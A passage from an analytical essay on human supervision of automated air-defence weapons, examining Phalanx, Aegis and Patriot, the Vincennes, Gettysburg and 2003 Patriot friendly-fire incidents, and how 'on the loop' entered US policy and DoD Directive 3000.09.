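where h₁ is the height of the radar and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. For a radar 15 metres up and a missile at 5 metres, d is about 25 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, somewhat below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 83 seconds. One flying at 800 metres per second covers it in 31.

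The time available is shorter than this, because the ship's missile has to intercept the attacker at a safe distance. Suppose, with invented figures, that the interception must happen at least 5 kilometres from the ship, that the ship's missiles fly at 900 metres per second, and that the crew need 3 seconds to see whether a shot has missed before they fire again.

| Time after the missile first appears | At 300 m/s | At 800 m/s |
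|---|---|---|
| It reaches the ship | 83 s | 31 s |
| Last moment to fire | 61 s | 19 s |
| Last moment to fire and still have time for a second shot | 50 s | 3 s |

Against the slower missile, a practised crew can probably identify the object, agree that it is hostile and fire, with time left for a second shot. To leave time for a second shot against the faster one, they would have to fire 3 seconds after it appeared, and the radar may need that long to confirm that it has found anything. If several missiles arrive at once and one officer needs 15 seconds to judge each, that officer can deal with four of the slower kind before the last moment to fire, but only one of the faster kind. A radar aircraft overhead can give everyone more time by detecting missiles beyond the ship's horizon.

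Phalanx is for missiles that get past the ship's other defences. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* covers a version that ranks threats at about 9,100 metres and opens fire at about 3,600. At 3,600 metres, the slower missile is 12 seconds from the ship and the faster one is 4.5 seconds away. The gun has two main modes. In automatic mode, its computer picks a target, fires, and judges whether it has destroyed it. In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, but an operator at a control panel fires the gun.

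Manual mode thus requires the operator to react and consent within those few seconds. In automatic mode the operator can override the gun, but at 4,500 rounds a minute, each second of hesitation lets it fire another 75 rounds. Kunstmann (2025), a Navy laboratory article in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, describes such guns as built to respond automatically, faster than humans can react. The operator's veto can therefore do little to correct those responses.

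### Deciding before the attack

Aegis reaches further than Phalanx and meets a greater variety of aircraft, so its crew need to tell it more about what it may shoot. They do this with *doctrine statements*, rules that pair a description of a track with a response. A track is the computer's running record of one detected object. The description can include the object's speed, altitude, bearing and identification. An invented statement might read:

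if altitude is below 100 m, and speed is above 250 m/s, and the track is approaching the ship, and there is no friendly identification, then engage automatically.

This envelope excludes an airliner cruising towards the ship at 10,000 metres, whatever the crew believes about the airliner, but includes a friendly jet making a low, fast pass with a broken identification device.

The response also depends on the operating mode. In manual operation, the crew order each engagement. In semi-automatic operation, the computer does more of the preparation, but a person still authorises the shot. In automatic operation, the system fires at any track that matches an active statement unless somebody stops it. A ship could use different modes for different tracks, for example by firing at low, fast objects from the open sea unless someone vetoes the shot, but requiring a person to approve every shot at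 anything near an air route.

After a statement is entered, the captain, or an officer acting on the captain's authority, decides when to activate it. The crew can stop automatic fire by ordering a hold, deactivating the statement, or using the firing key to keep missiles from leaving the launcher. The Department of Defense requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch such automatic functions on and off. Its directive on autonomous weapons exempts some supervised defensive systems from an extra review.

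Against a fast missile, people have to make most of the judgements before the missile appears. They set a limit of 100 metres rather than 500, decide what counts as friendly identification, and judge whether the danger of a raid justifies automatic fire that day. If those choices are wrong, a supervisor with 3 seconds to react will rarely correct the result. The veto is more useful before anything matches the rule. An officer who knows that friendly jets will return in ten minutes has time to deactivate the statement or change its limits. Work notes that Aegis and Patriot can return quickly to human control, and that this matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

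*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once the military fields a system. That seems only partly true of Aegis, because a captain can rewrite the rules at sea but cannot change the radar, displays or identification equipment. Two disasters show how much depends on this equipment.

### Iran Air flight 655

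On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. Rear Admiral William Fogarty and his team compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered for the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

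| | Ship's data tapes | Crew's reports and testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Civilian code only | A military code as well, linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The identification error began with a device that queries an aircraft by radio and displays the code it sends back. An operator selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The device did not follow the track automatically, so for almost 90 seconds it kept listening for replies near the runway while the airliner flew away. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply. The operator announced a possible F-14, and another crew member attached that label to the track on the large screens.

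The ship had detected the aircraft about seven minutes before shooting it down. Captain Will Rogers first heard of a possible threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks. When an officer warned that the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement. He had told his superior that he meant to fire at 20 nautical miles, but he held fire at that distance because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, judged that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft came within 10 nautical miles.

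In that last stretch, a petty officer kept calling out over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed this on without checking. His own console would have shown at a glance that the aircraft was climbing, but the large screens the senior officers shared could not display altitude as it changed. Medical specialists who joined the investigation suggested that the petty officer, convinced that he was watching an attack, had unconsciously fitted the evidence to that belief. One figure that crew members remembered, 7,800 feet, was the airliner's true altitude as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

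The senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal and censured the adviser. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive. In his view, the captain would have had to treat the aircraft as a threat anyway, because it had left a military airfield during a battle, was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. The Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure on Crowe's recommendation.

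The captain of the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 nautical miles away, considered the same aircraft and judged it no threat, partly because it was emitting no hostile radar signals and because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a commercial flight. This is some evidence against Crowe's view, but the *Sides* was not under fire and the aircraft wasn't flying towards it, so the frigate's crew had an easier decision.

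On the *Vincennes*, people took every step that led to the launch. The captain asked the task force commander for agreement, and the commander gave it on condition that the aircraft be warned first. The captain then turned the firing key. The missile supervisor asked for spoken confirmation of the order, received it, and pressed the button that authorised firing. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on.

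These approvals did little to catch the mistake because they were all based on the same reports. The task force commander was on another ship and had no live data to check them against. Adding another approver helps only if that person has a separate way of finding out what is true. If two people each catch 70 per cent of errors independently, only 9 per cent get past both, but if the second person knows only what the first has passed on, the figure may stay close to 30 per cent.

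The computer had the right altitude, but the officers believed their colleagues instead, so this was not a case of excessive trust in a machine. Fogarty wrote that if the captain had relied only on the computer's information, he might not have fired. Whether Aegis in automatic mode would have fired on the airliner depends on which rules were active. The Department of Defense removed the section on the ship's combat-system doctrine from the published investigation.

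The invented statement about sea-skimming missiles would not have matched the airliner, which was flying too high and too slowly. But an operator had marked the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. If a statement had set Aegis to engage any track with that label within 20 nautical miles, the same people would have died about a minute and a half earlier. The disaster is strong evidence that people under stress can approve a shot without examining it properly, but it provides little evidence about automatic fire.

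Some work suggests that better automation for combining and processing data might have prevented the shooting. This is plausible for the altitude, which the computer already had but did not show to the people who needed it. Identification is harder. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and its radar operators could not judge an aircraft's size. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider displaying altitude on the large screens and making the query device follow the selected track. Both changes would help a crew understand what they are seeing faster and still leave the decision to them.

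### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the USS *Gettysburg*, fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 jets that were returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The carrier had launched strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, and the Houthis had replied with drones and anti-ship missiles. The *Gettysburg*'s crew mistook the jets for more anti-ship missiles. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an account of the Navy's investigation, the two aviators in the first jet ejected before the missile hit it, and the other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet.

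The *Vincennes*'s computer had tracked the aircraft correctly, but much of the information reaching the *Gettysburg*'s crew was faulty. The system that identifies friendly aircraft by their coded replies had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions had dropped out in the preceding hours. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser. The radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

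The sailors on watch did not know that the identification system wasn't working. This is especially dangerous because, when the equipment has failed, a ship gets no friendly reply from either a missile or a friendly jet. A crew who know about the fault can look for other evidence, such as the carrier's landing schedule, but otherwise they will reasonably treat silence as a sign of an enemy. The Department of Defense's directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to give their operators transparent feedback on system status. The *Gettysburg* case shows why that feedback has to cover the equipment that supplies the weapon with information.

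The crew were also poorly prepared to work with the carrier. They had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with its group, had returned to the Red Sea three days earlier, and had taken no part in planning that day's strike. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary of the findings cites the lack of both joint training and "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people who speak up firmly when they see a mistake.

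Attempts to stop the shooting also failed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that by the time commanders saw the disaster coming, it was too late for "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire, to prevent it. TWZ adds that people on the *Gettysburg* ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The second launch is harder to excuse than the first, because the crew of the second jet saw the first one explode before they saw the *Gettysburg* fire at them. That left at least a short interval in which a call to cease fire could have helped, if it had reached someone who would act on it.

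Investigators held the captain responsible. They called his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted by Task & Purpose, but also found that action at several levels could have prevented it. The press accounts do not mention which mode Aegis was in, but the finding about the captain's decision suggests that a person approved the shots, as on the *Vincennes*.

Automatic fire might have done no better here. A doctrine statement that relied on the absence of a friendly reply would have treated a missing reply caused by broken equipment the same way the crew did. The speed condition in the invented statement would have protected a jet slowing down to land. But many attack drones are slow, and a captain who wanted automatic fire against them would have to lower the minimum speed until landing jets met it too. The captain could then exclude the path that aircraft follow to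 the carrier, but this would leave a gap through which a drone might reach the carrier.

A Navy officer told reporters that the identification problem extended beyond cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and its training organisation has begun 15 initiatives to prepare crews better for combat.

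## Patriot in 2003: supervisors who could not judge in time

Two decades before the *Gettysburg* fired on friendly jets, the US Army made similar mistakes with Patriot, its main air and missile defence system. In the first two weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. An American pilot also attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft.

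A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station for the crew. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which a crew member must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone stops it. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode therefore moves the crew from in the loop to on the loop. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts to improve its crews' vigilance after 2003.

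The Patriot batteries' task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a crew to manage each engagement by hand. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

### Three cases of mistaken identity

Early on 23 March, local time, two RAF Tornados were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They queried the object by radio and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings. The battery fired, and its missile hit the aircraft at about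 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator.

Coalition aircraft could answer radio queries in an encrypted code, Mode 4, or an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Board concluded that the Tornado's had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore couldn't see which aircraft were flying where across the wider area.

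The Board calls this isolation "autonomous" operation. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was in "autonomous mode", which is easy to misread as automatic fire. In the Board's account, the crew launched the missile. Hawley's account suggests that the system was in automatic mode, because commanders afterwards looked for a way to keep it in that mode without letting it fire. In either case, the crew had time to stop the shot but saw no reason to.

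The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. It is unclear how the Patriot computer classified the jet. According to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortars and left the radar and launcher on automatic. StrategyPage is a weak source for this, but if it is right, the weapon was running unsupervised and the crew had no chance to intervene.

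Other pilots had similar scares. The analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, describes aircrews releasing clouds of radar-reflecting strips, manoeuvring hard and calling radar aircraft for help when a Patriot locked on to them.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets checked again before a battery fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until somebody returned it to "ready". On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier over central Iraq when a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile. The command centre marked the track as a missile, and seconds later a second battery reported one heading for its own position. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary as finding that the matching reports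 made everyone "increasingly confident". Published accounts differ on what happened next.

According to Hawley, the officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant the crews to prepare, but did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and Lieutenant Nathan White died in his F/A-18. The Post reports instead that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The investigators, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, said the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's version. If Hawley is right, only standby status kept the launchers from firing, and the officer ended it without deciding to fire.

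### Built for a missile raid, used among friends

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged the missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, almost certainly destroying eight and probably destroying the ninth. The task force cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire events, but it identified several failings.

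Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and the radar aircraft did not reliably share what they detected, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The task force also found that the way Patriot operated did not suit the war. The system ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software, which would have suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, there were nine missiles to engage and some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 flights for each missile.

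The false-alarm arithmetic that Parasuraman and Riley applied to cockpit warnings shows how much this matters. Suppose the software recognises every real missile but mistakes 1 in 2,000 friendly flights for a missile. The error rate and the heavy raid in the table are invented.

| | Heavy missile raid | Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile missiles | 100 | 9 |
| Friendly flights | 100 | 41,000 |
| True missile alarms | 100 | 9 |
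| False missile alarms | 0.05 | 20.5 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 99.95% | about 31% |

A crew that trusted every alarm from the software would almost always be right in the raid, but wrong about two times in three in Iraq. For nine in ten alarms to be true in Iraq, the software could raise only one false alarm in all 41,000 flights. This understates the difficulty, because the coalition had about 60 batteries in the field and several might see the same aircraft. The task force estimated that batteries could have sighted aircraft millions of times.

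Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements, 2 of them against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of the engagements were mistakes. Yet the batteries fired on only about 1 in 20,500 friendly flights, a rate that would look excellent in a test report.

Alarms for anti-radiation missiles were even more likely to be false, however good the software. Aircraft usually launch these missiles, and the Iraqi air force was not flying, as the MIT physicist Theodore Postol pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. But the Army had based Patriot's criteria on the many types of anti-radiation missile in use around the world, and a Tornado descending to land met those criteria. The Board of Inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

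An envelope specifies what a machine may do in each situation, but not how often each situation will arise. The same limits can therefore be safe in one war and dangerous in the next, even if every component works as before. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that a human supervisor is useful when events overturn the assumptions behind a plan. A Patriot crew was badly placed to notice such a change, because the symbol on their screen looked the same whether such symbols were nearly always right or usually wrong, and the people who knew the numbers of friendly and enemy flights were at headquarters.

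### Hawley's account

Hawley traces the mismatch to the origin of the automatic mode. One of the manufacturer's engineers told him that its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone authorized Safeguard to begin, the computer largely ran the battle. Hawley considers that reasonable for a nuclear war, in which commanders would have accepted very high risks. But Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and objects are harder to tell apart.

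The early guidance, from 1984, was not to use the automatic mode, but crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley heard reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was pleased with Patriot after the war and began to rely on the mode. In 1992, he wrote a paper warning of the likely consequences. After the 2003 shootdowns, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

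Hawley gives several reasons why the crews could not "monitor and intervene". A general asked the laboratory how soldiers could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people can't do this reliably, and that the minute may be over before they have worked out what is going on. The crews also had few ways to step in. They could switch the automatic mode on or off or stop an engagement, but they could do little to adjust the computer's evaluation of a track while it was under way.

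The Army had meanwhile reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley argues, as Bainbridge had, that more automation requires more expertise. To overrule Patriot's computer, an operator has to know how it classifies objects, where it tends to go wrong and what else could produce the same symbol. Patriot crews had instead practised fixed drills, and they handled unfamiliar situations about as badly as the software did. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

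Hawley recommends that soldiers and commanders accept that the system makes mistakes, and learn from experience where they can trust it. He wants crews to train longer on difficult cases and stay in the job long enough to become experts. He also wants developers to test prototypes with skilled operators while the design can still change, because the usual Pentagon process leaves most testing until it is too late to redesign anything. He would keep the automatic mode, because he thinks a crew that distrusted the computer and interfered too much could be overwhelmed by a mass of ballistic missiles.

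This advice is in tension with Hawley's view that it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He also admits that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean. If he is right, training can only be part of the remedy. His paper also does not compare expert and ordinary crews facing the same false tracks, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

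### Would better supervision have saved the aircraft?

Someone could accept Hawley's facts and still blame the machines, arguing that faulty classification and missing identification misled the crews, and that more watchful people would have fired too. The Board of Inquiry's findings give this view some support. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the computer from classifying the Tornado as a missile, and the crew saw the track, queried it and followed their rules for self-defence.

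The F/A-18 case may support this view even more strongly. Hawley attributes the missile track to interference between radars. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, offers a mechanism. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse:

distance = speed of light × delay / 2.

If a battery mistakes the echo of a neighbour's pulse for its own, it times the echo from the wrong starting point. An error of 100 microseconds moves the apparent object by 15 kilometres. If the error grows by 10 microseconds every second, a "ghost" appears to move at 1,500 metres per second, a plausible speed for a ballistic missile. Postol calls this explanation an informed guess, but it fits Hawley's account. Hawley believes that the Patriot missile flew towards a target that did not exist, searched with its own radar, and found the F/A-18. Querying the track would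 then have been useless, because a ghost has no transponder. A second battery's report would also have been weak confirmation if the same interference affected both.

Patriot had suffered from hidden software faults before. American government auditors, cited by Ding (2024), found that one led to its failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991, when a Scud killed 28 soldiers. A veto does not help with this kind of error, in which the battery never fires.

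But the Board of Inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had enough time to avoid the mistake but did not know to use it, because their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

Waiting has a price, because the object might be real. Let p be the probability that it is, B the harm if waiting allows a real missile to hit the battery, and A the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. If waiting would reveal a friendly aircraft in time, then firing at once is better only when

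p × B > (1 − p) × A.

If the two harms are equal, p has to exceed one half to justify firing. For an anti-radiation missile in Iraq, p was probably close to zero, so the crew should have waited as long as they safely could. Their commanders could have worked this out before the war and written it into the rules, since no crew could be expected to do so in a minute with a missile apparently coming at them.

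A better grasp of the weapon could have prevented the F/A-18 shot, though closer attention to the screen might have changed nothing. An officer who remembered that the batteries were in automatic mode would have known what "ready" would do. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the missile in flight, which Hawley thought unfair. Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

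An incident at another command post suggests that expertise can improve supervision. Robert Riggs, a reporter who accompanied a Patriot unit, found that friendly aircraft had appeared on its screens as incoming missiles, according to CBS-11 News (2004). In an account preserved by the AI Incident Database, he describes operators staring at their screens when a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The technician presumably knew something about the system or the track that the operators did not.

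The case for blaming the machines is therefore right about vigilance, since crews who watched the same symbols more closely would probably still have fired. It is less convincing about knowledge of the system and information from outside the battery, either of which might have saved an aircraft. Repairing the identification equipment and tightening the criteria would probably have helped more, without relying on anyone's judgement in a crisis. But the military knew about these problems and had not solved them. Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000 and made further simulated mistakes in April 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

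### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Every shot needed the Air Force's specific approval. This put a person back in the loop, but that person was often too far away to answer before a ballistic missile landed. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction would have done. The Air Force still held the authority to approve shots when Hawley wrote in 2017.

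The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting safe corridors for returning aircraft, improving the links between air defence systems, and giving operators more control over Patriot's main actions. Giving operators more control depends on the other three changes, because operators can still act on wrong information. The *Vincennes* crew controlled every step of their engagement and still shot down an airliner because the reports they relied on were wrong. The RAF's reviewing commander recommended that every aircraft test its identification equipment with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of failure in that equipment.

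The Army added checks to the decision to fire and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, using cases like those of 2003. According to Hawley, it did not lengthen training much, and soldiers still moved on before they became experts. In tests of later software, crews continued to make similar mistakes, especially when events departed from the script. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office, observed in 2005 that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulations with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

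Patriot has since fought in conditions closer to those its automatic mode was meant for. CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) credits American and Qatari batteries with defeating an attack on Al Udeid air base in Qatar, with no casualties among either country's personnel. This is good evidence that Patriot can stop ballistic missiles, but it could already do that in 2003. Ukraine has used Patriot against Russian missiles since 2023, and its interception figures don't show whether supervision has improved either. To judge that, one would need to know how many friendly aircraft the batteries tracked, how often the computer misclassified one, and how often a crew stopped the shot.

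## How "on the loop" became military policy

Six years after the Patriot shootdowns, the US Air Force proposed to supervise its future drones in a similar way, with people watching machines that act by themselves. Its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) describes how unmanned aircraft might take over most air missions by mid-century. One of the plan's ten assumptions is that robust communications and command equipment will permit "supervisory control", which it follows with "man on the loop" in brackets. Sheridan and Verplank had used the term "supervisory control" for undersea machines.

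The quotation marks around the phrase suggest that people were already using it before the plan. But the plan, signed by the secretary and the chief of staff of the Air Force, gave the phrase official standing and tied it to a forecast about how machines would fight.

### Faster decisions and fewer pilots

The loop in this forecast is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of combat that the American fighter pilot John Boyd developed. A pilot sees an enemy aircraft, works out what it is doing, chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out, then starts again because the enemy has moved. A pilot who completes the cycle faster than the enemy can change the situation before the enemy has finished responding to the last change.

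The Air Force's planners expected computers to take a full part in every step of this cycle. They predicted that by 2047 technology would cut the cycle to "micro or nano-seconds", in effect reducing it to perceiving and acting. People would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring "the execution of certain decisions". The planners believed that adversaries wanted to automate their own drones, and that American drones would need this speed to counter them.

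The planners also hoped to save staff. In the near term, they expected automated basic flight to let one pilot control several aircraft. They expected this and related changes to cut the operators needed for transit flights by up to 40 per cent. Eventually, they expected one pilot to direct a swarm. The pilot could hardly approve every action of every aircraft, but might manage the swarm by only watching for problems.

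Automation has been slow to reduce the number of people needed to operate drones. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukrainian and Russian forces typically need three to six people to hit a target with one small attack drone. The comparison with the Air Force's plans is loose, because those plans were mostly for larger aircraft, but automation has evidently not yet freed these crews to supervise swarms.

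### The promise of instant override

The planners promised that people would still be able to override a drone, or change its level of autonomy, "instantaneously during the mission". This is hard to reconcile with the speeds they predicted. A person takes about 0.2 seconds to react to even a simple signal, and a drone with a one-microsecond decision cycle could complete 200,000 cycles in that time.

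A veto could still work if the harm arrived slowly enough. A drone that chooses a target in a microsecond may need another 20 seconds to fly within range, and its supervisor can use those seconds to intervene. But an instantaneous override shortens only the last of the steps that use up the available time, the delay before the command takes effect.

Giving the supervisor more drones makes noticing harder. Suppose a pilot checks n drones in turn, for t seconds each, and one of them chooses a wrong target at a random moment, B seconds before it can fire. The chance that the pilot looks at that drone before it can fire is

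(t + B) / (n × t),

or certainty if this comes to more than 1. With 10 seconds per drone and 20 seconds before firing, the chance is 75 per cent for 4 drones and only 25 per cent for 12. The pilot then still needs time to understand and decide. An alert could direct the pilot to the right drone sooner, but it would bring the problem of false alarms.

An override also needs a working link. The planners warned that there is "never a 100 percent guarantee" that a message will arrive, because equipment fails and enemies interfere. They recommended redundant links, which would make failure less likely. But if a drone can continue an attack without a link, an enemy who jams its radio prevents the supervisor from stopping the attack.

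The planners wanted commanders to decide how much autonomy to allow for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase, much as they set rules of engagement for people. If the drone's software enforces these limits, they don't depend on a pilot's reactions or a radio link. They would have to provide much of the control that the planners expected from the override.

The plan left political and military leaders to decide whether to let machines make lethal decisions at all, within what limits, and who would answer for mistakes. The planners wanted this debate to happen soon, so that the technology would not develop without guidance.

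### Three classes of weapon

*Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, helped spread the terms beyond the military. It called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and sorted robotic weapons into three classes. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and uses force only when a person commands it. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both by itself while an operator oversees it and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input.

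The report also treated an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the operator was in effect out of the loop. Hawley later concluded, similarly, that Patriot was in practice fully automated when its crew was poorly trained. On this view a stop button isn't enough to put someone on the loop. But it's hard to judge whether supervision is that limited without some measure of the operator's time, information and skill.

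### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on 21 November 2012. Human Rights Watch, in a review of the 2023 version, says the United States was the first country to publish such a detailed policy. The department reissued the directive in 2017 without substantive change and replaced it in January 2023. *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributes the 2023 version to changes in the department and the world, and to a rule that directives need periodic renewal.

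The word "loop" does not appear in the directive. Its central requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not oblige anyone to approve each shot, or even to watch the weapon while it operates.

An article in Providence, an American magazine on Christianity and foreign policy, complains that Pentagon officials keep assuring audiences that a human will always be in the loop, although this has never been the policy for conventional weapons. For nuclear weapons, the Defense Department did promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using them.

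The confusion persisted in 2026. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Pentagon official who claimed that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is true only if the loop includes the decision to switch the weapon on, and by that definition almost any weapon has a human in the loop.

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the targets. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) matches the first two categories below to the loop terms. The third match follows from the definitions.

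| Pentagon category | Who selects the targets | Nearest loop term |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects individual targets or a specific group | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon selects them, and an operator can end the engagement | On the loop |
| Other autonomous | The weapon selects them without further intervention | Out of the loop |

The Pentagon counts a weapon with a person on the loop as autonomous, even if that person is watching closely and has plenty of time to intervene.

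The same weapon can change categories depending on how it is used. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", and Just Security reports that they can carry out an entire mission by themselves. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision to attack or abort. An Altius used that way is semi-autonomous because it needs the operator's consent to attack. If its users let it attack unless the operator objected, it would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

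### Which weapons need senior approval

The category matters because some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before deployment. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

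Before development, the reviewers check that the design allows for appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target. They also check that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commanders intend and that, if it cannot, it will stop or get further input from its operator. Before deployment, they check that realistic tests support these claims and that the operators have adequate training. If the department substantially changes the weapon's algorithms, targets or intended environment, the weapon needs a new review.

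Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode meant for autonomous operation. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they select only objects, not people, as targets and protect occupied bases, vehicles or ships from attacks that are urgent or come in overwhelming numbers. This exemption fits the defensive roles of Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot, whose crews would often lack the time to approve every shot. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft. The last exemption covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming a radar.

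Human Rights Watch accepts that the exemption for local defence may be legitimate but calls the exempt weapons semi-autonomous. The Department of Defense classifies them as operator-supervised autonomous weapons, so the exemption applies to weapons with a person on the loop.

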